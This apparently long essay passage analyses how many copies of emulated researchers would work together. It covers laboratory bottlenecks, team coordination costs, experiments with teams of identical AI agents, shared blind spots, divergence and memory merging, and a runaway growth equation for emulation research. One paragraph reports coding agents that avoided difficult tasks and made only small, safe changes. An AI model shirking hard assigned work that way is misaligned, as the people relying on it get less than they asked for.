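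Mathematicians face no such queue, because they need no apparatus and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm a formal proof automatically. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will speed up formal and theoretical subjects first, and this has happened. Hall says that AI has solved open problems in mathematics but has not yet had a comparable effect in biology or chemistry. The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic released in December needed no experiment.

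This contrast is good evidence that f matters, but it doesn't show that λ is high in mathematics. The AI systems that prove theorems are fast and have become more capable each year, so we can't infer from their success what more mathematicians of equal ability would achieve at human speed. Some of the work on a long proof also has to happen in sequence, because nobody can use a lemma until someone has thought of it, and an important new definition may take years to lead to the next one.

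### Building more laboratories

To tell whether people or equipment limit a field, Yudkowsky proposed checking whether its laboratories close at night. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, so doubling the number of astronomers would mostly lengthen the queue. But most laboratories stand empty while their researchers sleep, which suggests that researchers are the scarcer resource. Running a laboratory around the clock instead of 40 hours a week would provide 4.2 times as much use of the same equipment. Copies could work in shifts to design the experiments and read the results.

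Beyond that, an operator would have to build more laboratories. Yudkowsky expected investment to flow to whatever was holding research back, so cheap researchers would make better instruments more profitable. Forethought's equation gives an idea of the benefit, if laboratories play the same part in chemistry that computing power plays in AI research. A hundred times as many researchers would make research 4 times as fast with the same laboratories, and 16 times as fast with a hundred times as many laboratories.

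The laboratories could easily cost more than the copies. At $200,000 a year each, a million copies cost $200 billion a year. If each copy also needed a laboratory place costing $300,000 a year, including equipment, materials and technicians, the total would be $500 billion. With Forethought's equal weights for thinking and experiments, an operator with only $200 billion a year would do best to split the budget evenly between them, which would pay for 500,000 copies and about 330,000 laboratory places.

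Emulations also have no hands, so living technicians or robots would have to carry out their experiments. The number of trained technicians would limit the number of laboratories, though robots could replace some technicians. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots will probably be better and cheaper by the time emulation arrives, perhaps because AI systems and copied engineers have improved them.

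More laboratories would shorten the queue for equipment without shortening the experiments. An operator could give a thousand compounds to a thousand groups of mice at once, but would still have to wait for the mice to grow old to learn whether any compound extended their lives. Enrolling ten times as many patients in a trial would reveal a common side effect sooner, but not a harm that takes five years to develop. Building a particle accelerator also takes years, and physicists need its results before they decide what to build next.

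A state with a million copies would see results much sooner in some fields than in others. Codebreakers and software engineers could begin at once because they need little besides computers. Researchers developing new drugs and materials would have to wait for laboratories, and part of the budget for copies would have to go to the buildings, machines and people needed to test their ideas.

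## Coordination costs and shared blind spots among copies

A state could put a million copied codebreakers to work at once, but they would have to divide up the problem, share their findings, and combine the results. Copies of one person would find some of this easier than a million strangers would. They would also tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

### Why large teams slow down

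Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. Someone has to train the newcomers and divide the work again, and everyone has more people to talk to. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Ten people form 45 pairs, a thousand form about 500,000, and a million form about 500 billion.

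If each person works 2,000 hours a year and has to spend ten of those hours with each colleague, each member of a team of n has 2,000 − 10(n − 1) hours left for research. The team's total research time is largest at about 100 people and falls to zero at 201. At 100, everyone spends about half their time talking, so the team does about as much research as 50 people who never talk.

Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. Brooks pointed out that dividing labour and specialising jobs reduces the need for communication, which is why organisations take the form of trees. If every manager supervises ten people, a million workers need about 111,000 managers in six layers, and the tree has 1.1 million links instead of 500 billion. But a message between two distant workers may have to pass through eleven managers. If each manager passes on 90% of the useful information they receive,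 only 31% reaches the recipient.

Large teams also do a different kind of research. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects for *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it was based on, and as developing an existing idea if later authors usually cited both. Disruptiveness fell by about 70 percentiles as teams grew from one member to 50. Most of the fall remained when they compared the same scientists in smaller and larger teams, so it isn't simply due to who joins large teams. The score may understate the disruptiveness of papers with long reference lists, because later authors have more chances to cite one of those references.

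An operator who wanted disruptive work could divide a million copies into 200,000 teams of five. Small teams in Wu, Wang and Evans's data drew more on older and less popular ideas than large teams did, and different teams presumably chose different ideas. If every team consisted of copies of the same person, many might pick the same neglected idea.

### What copying makes cheaper

Copying removes much of the work of getting to know colleagues. A scientist who wants a collaborator has to find one, judge the person's ability from papers and references, and risk being wrong. A copy already knows how good the other copies are and what they find boring. Copies also share a vocabulary, so they can read each other's half-finished notes and tell when "probably" means 60% and when it means 95%.

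Copies should also find it easier to trust each other and agree on aims. *Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals among the advantages digital minds could get from duplication. But copies with identical desires can still be rivals, because if the original wanted to lead the laboratory and win the prize, each copy will want those things for itself.

Brooks thought a good design had to come from one mind or "a very small number of agreeing resonant minds". Ordinary projects can't have many such minds, but a clan of copies could put a thousand of them on the same design. If copying reduced the time each member needed to spend with each colleague from ten hours a year to one, the best size for a team without a hierarchy would rise from 100 to 1,000. For a million copies to work without a hierarchy, that time would have to fall to 3.6 seconds a year, so a clan of that size would still need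 managers.

Those managers would have to divide the problem into parts, which requires understanding it. A copy who has spent a month on an experiment has learned things that the others can learn only by reading or listening. Somebody also has to make the separate results fit together. Before being copied, the emulation could agree that copy number one will be in charge, but that agreement might not last once another copy knew more about the problem.

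### How teams of identical AI agents coordinate

Engineers already run teams of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents that run on the same model resemble a clan in that they start out identical, as copies from one saved state would.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could craft a stone wall in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could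 see, so only the third agent's work was needed. Averaged over all tasks, teams scored almost the same as single agents.

The losses probably overstate what a clan would suffer. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total amount of computing as a single agent, so each added member left less for the others, whereas an operator who adds a copy also adds the hardware to run it. The effect of how well a task divides is more likely to carry over to clans, because it comes from the task. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team took grew roughly as n^1.72, close to the n^2 growth that Brooks's count implies. They tested at most nine agents, and one of the two models they tried at different team sizes did best with seven.

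The number of messages may grow more slowly as teams get larger. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded every message in 1,902 runs of a programming exercise by agents that all used the same model. On one task, teams of two sent about 6 messages, teams of four sent 28 and teams of eight sent 71. Much of this growth came from pairs of agents contacting each other for the first time, early in the run. On a longer task, teams of eight and sixteen both sent about 47 messages, because the larger teams mostly addressed everyone at once. This reduces the number of messages agents have to write, but not the number they have to read. If each of a million copies sent the whole clan one message a day, every copy would have a million messages to read daily.

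Dividing a task can create a problem that discussion does not solve, as one failure in these runs shows. The task was to calculate invoices in eight steps. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed all ten. The instructions were to leave the tax unrounded when calculating it, and to round everything when formatting the invoice at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent had both instructions, but in the teams of eight they were split between two agents, who never agreed on the rule despite discussing rounding in every run. Human copies could make the same mistake, but probably only once, because they would remember it, while the agents in each run had no memory of the earlier failures.

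Destefanis and Aste also found that telling one agent it was the coordinator did not reliably improve the results. This held when they repeated part of the experiment in a setup where the agents could not access the test answers. Wilson Lin of the coding company Cursor, by contrast, found a hierarchy essential. In Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, twenty agents of equal rank shared a file for claiming tasks, and they spent so much time waiting for access to it that they did only as much work as one to three agents. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

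Lin then made some agents planners, who divided the work and could appoint planners beneath them. The others completed their assigned tasks without talking to one another. Hundreds of agents worked on a web browser this way and submitted about 1,000 changes an hour at the peak. The two findings are compatible if a leader needs authority as well as a title. Destefanis and Aste's coordinators were given their role only by a sentence in their instructions, whereas Lin's planners controlled who did what. A clan that merely named a leader might have the same trouble as Destefanis and Aste's group.

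Lin's report is a company's account of its own system, and the number of changes is weak evidence of their quality. Still, the report suggests that a large group of identical workers can keep producing if it tolerates some mistakes. When Lin required every change to be completely correct, a single small error could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it. Lin also removed an agent that had to approve everyone's work because it had become a bottleneck. This approach is workable in software because programmers can usually repair an error later. A clan designing a nuclear reactor would have less freedom to work this way.

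The clearest case of identical agents getting in one another's way comes from Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published early in 2026, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. While there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, each agent picked a different one. When they tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, with a different random selection for each agent, so that the agents encountered different bugs. The team finished a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000.

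This example is weaker evidence about the effects of similarity than it appears. Compiling Linux was a single task that stopped at the first obstacle, so sixteen different programmers would have hit the same bug. Copies have a further problem when a task allows many approaches, because they may all choose the same one.

### When a thousand attempts count as one

Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If ten different researchers, each with that chance, try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Now suppose the chance is 10% because the researcher's usual approach suits one problem in five and succeeds half the time when it does. Copies of the researcher share that approach, so they all fail if it doesn't suit the problem, and no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 20%.

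| Number of attempts | Unrelated researchers | Copies of one original | Equal numbers of copies of ten originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 20% | 65% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 20% | 89% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 20% | 89% |

The table assumes that different people's approaches are unrelated, which overstates how well the ten originals would do if they all trained in the same department. It also assumes copies never change their approach. Some would after a year of failure, and their different experiences would lead them in different directions. But if copies overlap even half as much as in this example, the parallel exponent, λ, would be lower for a single clan than for a field of different people.

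Copies also share blind spots when they check each other's work. Suppose any reader of a proof has a 20% chance of missing a particular mistake. Three unrelated readers would all miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of a copy's misses come from a blind spot that all the copies share, three copies would all miss the mistake about 10% of the time, and a thousand copies would do hardly any better. The problem is worse if another copy wrote the proof, because the author's mistakes are especially likely to fall in the shared blind spot.

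Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to measure this kind of overlap:

effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Averaging the answers of N people is as reliable as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's answers. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand people are equivalent to about five independent ones when ρ is 0.2, and to about 1.1 when ρ is 0.9. The formula applies only when everyone answers the same question. If each copy calculates a different part of a table, a thousand copies can do a thousand times the work of one.

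Nobody knows what ρ, the correlation between errors, would be for copies of a person. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, which implies that a huge crowd is worth between three and ten independent people. The average was 0.77 for three language models from different companies answering 568 forecasting questions. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

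Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting couldn't identify which one. The weaker models may also have outvoted the best one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. If the same is true of people, choosing originals only for their ability would make their errors more alike.

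These studies compare different models, and identical ones overlap even more. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran up to 30 agents on one small model and had them answer difficult multiple-choice questions, then debate them. By their measure of variety, the 30 agents gave about as many different answers as one agent would. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, 30 agents working alone counted as about six, and debate reduced this to 1.8. Agents that reconsidered their own answers without debating improved about as much as those that debated. Low variety isn't always a fault, since agents that all answer correctly will also agree.

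Identical agents can still catch some of one another's errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams that checked their members' work made 23% fewer factual errors than a single agent. Many mistakes are slips that the same mind would notice on a second reading, so copies would be good at finding them.

Language models share errors partly because they learned from much of the same text. Copies of a person start with the same brain and education, so their errors are probably more alike than those of any two living scientists. The values of ρ for language models do not carry over to copied researchers, because a research problem can take years and offers far more ways to proceed than a multiple-choice question.

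### Ability against diversity

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a mathematical case for varied teams in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, problem solvers looked for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Every solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. It tried them in order, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a team, each solver started where the previous one had stopped. Teams of the ten best solvers reached about 92.6 on average, and teams of ten random solvers reached about 94.5. The best solvers had similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places. Ten copies of the best solver would do no better than one, because every copy would stop where the first did.

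Their theorem generalises this result. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that every answer short of the best can be improved by some kind of solver, and that one kind of solver is better on average than all the rest. If the pool of candidates is large enough, a random team will outperform an equally large team of the best. This is because a very large pool contains so many copies of the best solver that they fill the whole team of the best, and they all get stuck on the same answers. When a large random team reaches an answer short of the best, some member can improve it.

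Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this nearly assumes the conclusion. The theorem compares a team that is certain to reach the best answer with clones of one solver who sometimes can't. She also found an error in the proof, which an extra assumption fixes, and argued that the simulation shows the value of randomness in a search rather than diversity.

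Thompson's criticism is convincing when people cite the theorem as advice on hiring, because no employer can fill a team with clones of the best applicant. An operator of emulations can, so the theorem's artificial case fairly describes a newly started clan. The theorem still doesn't show that a random crowd would outperform a clan of great mathematicians, because it doesn't specify how large the random team must be and assumes that everyone recognises a better answer as soon as someone finds it. But an operator would be choosing between copying one excellent researcher and copying several, and that comparison favours diversity much more.

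A reader commenting on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'* warned that "a billion einsteins might ignore quantum physics". The reader reasoned that if all the copies expect a line of research to be worthless, nobody will try it. Copies searching the scientific literature would also tend to follow up the same references.

Einstein is an awkward example because he helped found quantum physics, starting with his 1905 paper on light. But he never accepted the later theory as complete, and he spent much of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics, which he never found. A billion copies of him made in 1905 might have developed quantum physics sooner. If the copies had been made in 1950, they would probably have worked on the unified theory instead. Because scanning is destructive, an operator would be more likely to get the older Einstein.

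### Several originals, different training and assigned dissent

The most direct remedy is to copy more people. In the worked example, using three originals instead of one raises the highest possible chance of success from 20% to 49%, and using ten raises it to 89%. The loss of talent would be small by comparison, because even copies of the tenth-best researcher would produce only about a quarter less than copies of the best. Dividing the copies among the top ten would reduce output by less than that.

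Experiments with AI agents mostly support this. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many varied agents it took to match 16 identical ones. When the agents used the same model but had different personas, such as a mathematician or a careful logician, it took 8 if they voted and 12 if they debated. It took 4 when the team mixed models, and 2 when it varied both models and personas. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing three families of models was the only change they tested that raised the limit on effective team size, though only from about 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions.

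Both studies used mostly small models, and Yang and colleagues compared mixed teams with the average of the three models, so a mixed team may have gained simply by including the best one. Kim and colleagues found less benefit with stronger models. Among 13 mixed teams, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower than teams of only the strong model, while those without a coordinator scored two points higher. Many of these mixed teams combined a strong model with a weaker one. An operator who added originals much less able than the first would create the same kind of mix, so several nearly equal originals are a better choice than one exceptional researcher and a group picked at random.

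Training copies in different subjects would help too, probably more than the results with personas suggest. A persona is a sentence or two of instructions, whereas years of training would teach a copy methods that the others have never used. But the copy might still find the same ideas elegant and dismiss the same ones as a waste of time.

An operator can also tell some copies to attack the clan's favourite theory. Carlini gave one agent the job of criticising the compiler's design, though he did not measure the effect. Among people, pretending to disagree seems to work less well than actually disagreeing. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people produced more original ideas after hearing someone who held the opposing view than after hearing someone who only pretended to. A copy criticising its own clan would also be looking for mistakes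 with the same mind that made them, so a copy of a rival scientist would be a better choice.

Keeping copies apart takes almost no effort. Since debate made Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents more alike, a clan should collect independent judgements before its members discuss a question. It could also start a copy from an old saved state and have that copy review a project without knowing which approach the others preferred. This would remove any bias from years of working on the project, but not the biases the original had when scanned.

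Blind spots matter least when something outside the clan can reveal the error. A proof checker will reject a false proof even if a million copies believe it, and an experiment can refute a theory they all accept. A state that relied on copies of one loyal researcher for secret work would have fewer such checks. The copies might design a cipher, fail to break it, and declare it safe, when a rival state's researchers, who think differently, could quickly find the weakness.

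## How copies diverge and whether their learning can be merged

Two copies of one saved state begin to diverge when they receive different inputs. As they become less alike, they share fewer blind spots but become harder to coordinate.

### Two copies of one chemist

Suppose an operator starts two copies of a chemist and gives one a problem about batteries and the other a problem about catalysts. Their brain activity would differ within seconds, while their memories, skills, habits and loyalties would diverge more slowly. If the software had no randomness and both copies received exactly the same inputs, they would stay identical, and the second would produce nothing new.

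By Monday evening, each copy remembers measurements and conversations that the other doesn't. If the battery chemist stopped work, the catalyst chemist couldn't take over without a briefing. Skills take longer to diverge. After several months, the battery chemist might recognise a failing cell from the shape of a curve without being able to explain how. Habits, such as which result to check first, would probably change over a year or more, and the two would gradually lose the shared shorthand that made each other's notes easy to read.

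A copy's loyalty could change slowly or all at once. One copy might grow attached to a project whose manager keeps promises, while another might object after learning how the operator intends to use the results. The operator could restore the earlier loyalty by going back to the saved state, but would lose everything the copy had learned since.

A year is only 2% of a fifty-year-old's life, so after a year the copies would probably still be far more alike than any two other chemists. How soon their divergence matters depends on what the operator wants from them. They stop being interchangeable within a day, but even after ten years they might still be too similar to review each other's theories independently.

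### Twins, fish and mice

The closest evidence on how copies would diverge comes from people and animals with the same genes. Plomin (2024) reports in *Nonshared environment* that at least half of the variation in mental health problems comes from influences that children in the same family don't share, though this figure includes measurement error. In *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, the correlation between identical twins at age 12 was 0.69 for conduct disorder but only 0.28 for depression. Researchers have looked for the causes of these differences for thirty years, especially in how parents treat each child, but have explained only 1 to 2% of the variation. Plomin suggests that much of the rest may be random, including noise in biological processes.

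Researchers can control the environment better with animals. Amazon mollies are fish that reproduce by cloning and need no parental care, so each one can be put in its own identical tank on the day it is born. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) found that the fish still behaved differently, and that growing up with more company did not affect how much they varied. For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 of them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The fish already differed in swimming speed on their first day, and the differences gradually widened.

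In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 of these fish for four weeks, some in water with a predator's scent. Differences between individuals accounted for a growing share of the variation in behaviour, with or without the scent. The researchers concluded that these differences begin before birth.

Genetically identical mice can diverge even when they live together. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues kept 40 of them in a stimulating shared environment for three months, and some of their traits became more variable than those of mice in standard cages (*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, 2018). Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues tracked 38 mice in a network of 70 connected cages for 12 weeks (*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, 2023). Some continued to roam widely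 while others roamed less and less. The sizes of different brain regions were more closely correlated among the persistent explorers than among the others. This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show how much any one brain changed.

These results are a weak guide to copied researchers. Twins and cloned fish share genes but grow different brains, whereas two copies start with the same brain, including all its memories. Copies of a scientist would also be adults, whose brains change less easily than those of young animals. Swimming speed also has little to do with scientific judgement. Still, the mouse results suggest that sharing an environment does not keep individuals alike. An operator who gave a thousand copies identical offices should expect them to diverge, because each would do slightly different things and learn from the results.

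### Why two sets of memories can't simply be added

An operator might let two copies of a researcher diverge and later combine what they had learned. Copies of one person are better suited to this than emulations of different people, because every neuron in one copy starts with a counterpart in the other. The operator could compare each copy with the saved state they both started from, list how every synapse had changed, and apply both lists of changes to that saved state.

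Merging is difficult because each memory is spread over many synapses, and the same neurons take part in many memories. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and a certain smell gives it an input of 8 in the saved state. The battery chemist's learning strengthens one synapse, which raises the input to 9.5. The catalyst chemist's learning strengthens a different synapse by the same amount. The smell doesn't make the neuron fire in either copy, but in a merged brain with both changes the input would be 11 and the neuron would fire, a response that neither copy had learned. If one copy had strengthened a synapse and the other had weakened the same one, the changes would cancel and both copies' learning would be lost. Across hundreds of trillions of synapses, such errors could damage old memories as well as new ones.

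Brains face a milder form of this problem whenever they learn. In *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, a new experience caused forgetting when the neurons it activated became part of the core of an existing memory's network, but not when they stayed at its edge. *Purely STDP-based assembly dynamics* simulated networks that store each memory in a group of strongly connected neurons. The networks could store groups that shared some neurons, but these groups tended either to fuse or to separate completely.

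It may be possible to separate one copy's memories from the rest. According to *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity in the mouse retrosplenial cortex links contextual memories*, memories formed close together in time share neurons, but researchers think each depends on its own synaptic changes. Software that could identify those changes might be able to transfer a memory. But *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling* found that neurons holding a memory change how they package their DNA over several weeks. It proposes that this makes them respond less to new events, which helps preserve the memory. Adding a year of another copy's memories all at once would bypass this slow process.

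### Connecting brains

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, propose connecting brains so that each can use what the other knows. Their example is an economist and a physicist. Seeing a link between the two subjects might take deep knowledge of both, and neither expert would know which parts of their own subject to explain to the other. If their brains were connected, they might notice the link without having to explain anything.

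The simplest proposal is to connect two brains the way the two halves of a single brain are connected. In a human, 200 to 250 million nerve fibres join the halves, and Sotala and Valpola think that joining two minds would take at least millions of connections. One implant they describe, from 2006, had 96 electrodes. Cutting the fibres between the halves produces a split brain, which has two minds with separate knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola expect connecting two brains to do the reverse, producing one mind that could draw on both sets of memories but attend to only one thing at a time. If someone later disconnected them, each brain would keep only the knowledge that had reached it while they were joined.

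Sotala and Valpola propose allowing several lines of thought at once with an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that could connect to other people's. They assume that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, handles all kinds of information in roughly the same way, and cite as evidence people who learn to see through a device that stimulates the tongue. They also assume that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex produces attention, and that cortical areas would naturally pass information to the exocortex. But for all the lines of thought to share a memory, the exocortex would have to combine the synaptic changes that each one caused, which is the same unsolved problem as before. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that their argument skips many details that only experiments can settle.

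Sotala and Valpola's third route is to emulate people first and connect them in software, which would remove the need for electrodes. Copies from one saved state should be easier to connect than strangers, since their neurons correspond. Someone would still have to choose millions of connections, and the brains would have to learn to use them. If a thousand connected copies shared one focus of attention, they would use the hardware of a thousand researchers to think about one thing at a time. A clan would benefit more if one mind could receive another's memories but keep its own thought processes, which Sotala and Valpola treat as a special case.

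AI developers already pool what copies of a model learn. They can train the next version on records of the most successful work by thousands of copies, although this can weaken older skills unless they mix in earlier material. They can also combine models' weights, the numbers that correspond roughly to synaptic strengths. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) averaged the weights of image classifiers that had been trained in different ways from the same pretrained network. The average could be more accurate than the best single classifier. But merging models with different specialties usually produces a model somewhat worse at each specialty than the original specialist. Averaging networks that were trained separately from the beginning generally fails unless someone first matches up their neurons. Copies of a person would at least have the same starting point. However, developers can make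 a thousand merged models and discard the bad ones, whereas a failed merger of two emulations might leave a person with a damaged mind.

### Saving a copy after it has learned

In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, Shulman described a way to use many copies without merging them. The operator regularly saves an emulation's state and identifies the saved state in which it worked best. For each short job, the operator starts a copy from that state, collects the result and ends the copy. Suppose an ordinary emulation works eight hours in every 24, and its best hour is twice as productive as its average working hour. Short-lived copies always working at that best-hour rate would produce six times as much on the same hardware. Shulman expected a severalfold gain for jobs that take less than about an hour.

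Research rarely fits into an hour, because a researcher has to learn the problem first. If a copy spends T hours learning and then works for W hours before the operator ends it, the useful share of its time is W/(T + W). Shulman suggests taking another snapshot after the learning, so that only one copy has to learn the problem. If N copies start from that snapshot and each works W hours, the useful share of the total time becomes NW/(T + NW). The figures below are for a problem that takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to learn.

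| Hours each copy works (W) | Useful share if every copy learns the problem | Useful share if 100 copies start from one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 67% |
| 40 | 9% | 91% |
| 400 | 50% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 83% | 99.8% |

Without a snapshot, ending copies after a week would waste nearly all the hardware. With one, it wastes very little.

Shulman also suggested improving the saved state by selection. An operator could give thousands of copies different kinds of training, test them all, and use the best as the template for the next round. Suppose the trained copies differ in output with a σ of 0.1, much less than the spread among living researchers. The best of 1,000 would produce about 38% more than the median copy, easily enough to win a market in which a 5% advantage is decisive. Training 1,000 copies for a year at $200,000 each would cost $200 million. The true gain would be smaller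 if luck inflated the best copy's test results, as it inflates a living researcher's record.

The method requires copies that accept being temporary. Shulman cited a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying that the person dies. Someone who identifies with any sufficiently similar mind might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a party. But the survey covered a single successor, not other copies of the same person. A copy might also mind losing a month of work more than losing one evening.

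### What copies can pass on in notes

When an operator ends a short-lived copy, everything it learned is lost except what it wrote down. Suppose 100 copies work for 40 hours each, and a main copy then spends half an hour reading each report before the operator takes a new snapshot. Each round takes 90 hours, 50 of which are reading, so the 100 copies do as much work as 44 copies that never stop. A thousand copies would do as much as 74, and no number of copies could do more than 80, because every 40 hours of work requires half an hour of reading. The operator could use the idle hardware for other problems, but that wouldn't speed up work on this one.

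If copies worked for 400 hours before reporting and their reports still took half an hour to read, the limit would rise to 800. But each report would have to leave out much more. Several copies could share the reading, though no single copy would know everything the group had learned.

In late 2018, the research organisation Ought tested how well people can continue one another's work from notes. Volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, with each new player taking over the previous player's notes and code. In total, 98 people made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four (Ought, 2018). According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans), a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle.

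One participant remembered opening a ten-page document and sometimes spending the whole turn reading, which makes W zero. On another puzzle, one wrong line of code remained until the end of a chain of 41 players. Players made more progress when someone had left them a small job they could do without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The relay doesn't fairly measure how much performance suffers when work is handed over. Each puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work on average, and some players might not have been able to solve the puzzles alone. Goldhaber and Evans thought that practice would help, and they did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work. In separate sessions, Ought had groups divide up reading questions from an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each part. Questions that would take one person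 five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way.

Checking an argument in pieces was also difficult. Ought (2020) asked people to judge claims about film reviews they had not read. One expert broke the case for each claim into steps supported by quotations, another chose quotations against it, and each judge saw only one step. With no argument, the combined judgements were right 55% of the time. One layer of argument raised this to 65%, and two layers to 69%. However, Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the results, and under other rules accuracy with two layers was as low as 55%. Some mistakes occurred because no short quotation could supply the context. One review called a film's characters "kids" and "brats", and only details scattered through the text showed that they were adults.

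Copies started from a recent snapshot would do much better than these strangers, because they would remember the problem and all the work up to the snapshot. They would need notes only for what other copies had learned since then. How much those notes leave out depends on the work. If 99 of 100 copies try approaches that fail, each may be able to report the failure in a page. The operator can then use the successful copy as the next snapshot, with everything it learned intact. But if all 100 have become experts on different parts of a large problem, keeping only one means losing the expertise of the other 99.

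### One common state or many specialists

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected to relying on a single saved state. He wrote that when copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their adaptations. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. A clan that allowed only short-lived copies of one central emulation could therefore produce far less innovation.

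Suppose one copy trains as a chemist and scores 100 in chemistry and 20 in statistics. Another trains as a statistician and has the opposite scores. A third divides its time and scores 70 in both. The third copy has the best average, 70 compared with 60. But if the operator kept only that copy, the clan's best score in each field would be 70 instead of 100.

An operator can avoid this loss by keeping a separate snapshot of each specialist. Hanson expects something similar, with all the workers doing a certain range of tasks being copies of one intensely trained emulation. That range could be wide for contract lawyers, but it is probably narrow for researchers, because each discovery changes what the next researcher on that problem needs to know. A practical compromise would be to let specialists live for years and keep learning, with each one starting short-lived copies for jobs that take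 a few hours.

A clan organised this way would lose some advantages of being copies. The chemist and the statistician would remember the same childhood, but after ten years of separate training they would have to explain their subjects to each other in words, like Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist.

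## When emulated researchers make emulation cheaper

Experts on emulation software could matter more to a clan than any other specialists, because they can make emulation cheaper, and the savings pay for more copies, including more copies of those experts. Carl Shulman worked out this feedback in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He argued that once a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it costs to hire an engineer, its progress depends on how much hardware it has, because it can always run more copies of its experts.

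### Shulman's growth equation

Shulman used three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and copies have spent on improving emulation. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as s rises. The project therefore has h × e copies at work, each adding one researcher-year per year, so

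ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman did not say how e depends on s. The simplest assumption is e = c·s^k, where c is a constant and k measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. If k is 0.5, quadrupling accumulated research doubles the efficiency of emulation. The growth rate of s is then h·c·s^(k−1). When k is below 1, this rate falls as s grows, so each doubling of s takes longer than the last. When k is exactly 1, s doubles at regular intervals. When k is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the equation has s reaching infinity in a finite time.

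Suppose 5,000 people worked for ten years to make emulation affordable, so s starts at 50,000 researcher-years. If the project now has hardware for a million copies, those copies will add another 50,000 researcher-years in 18 days. The table gives the time needed for three successive tenfold cuts in the cost of emulation on the same hardware.

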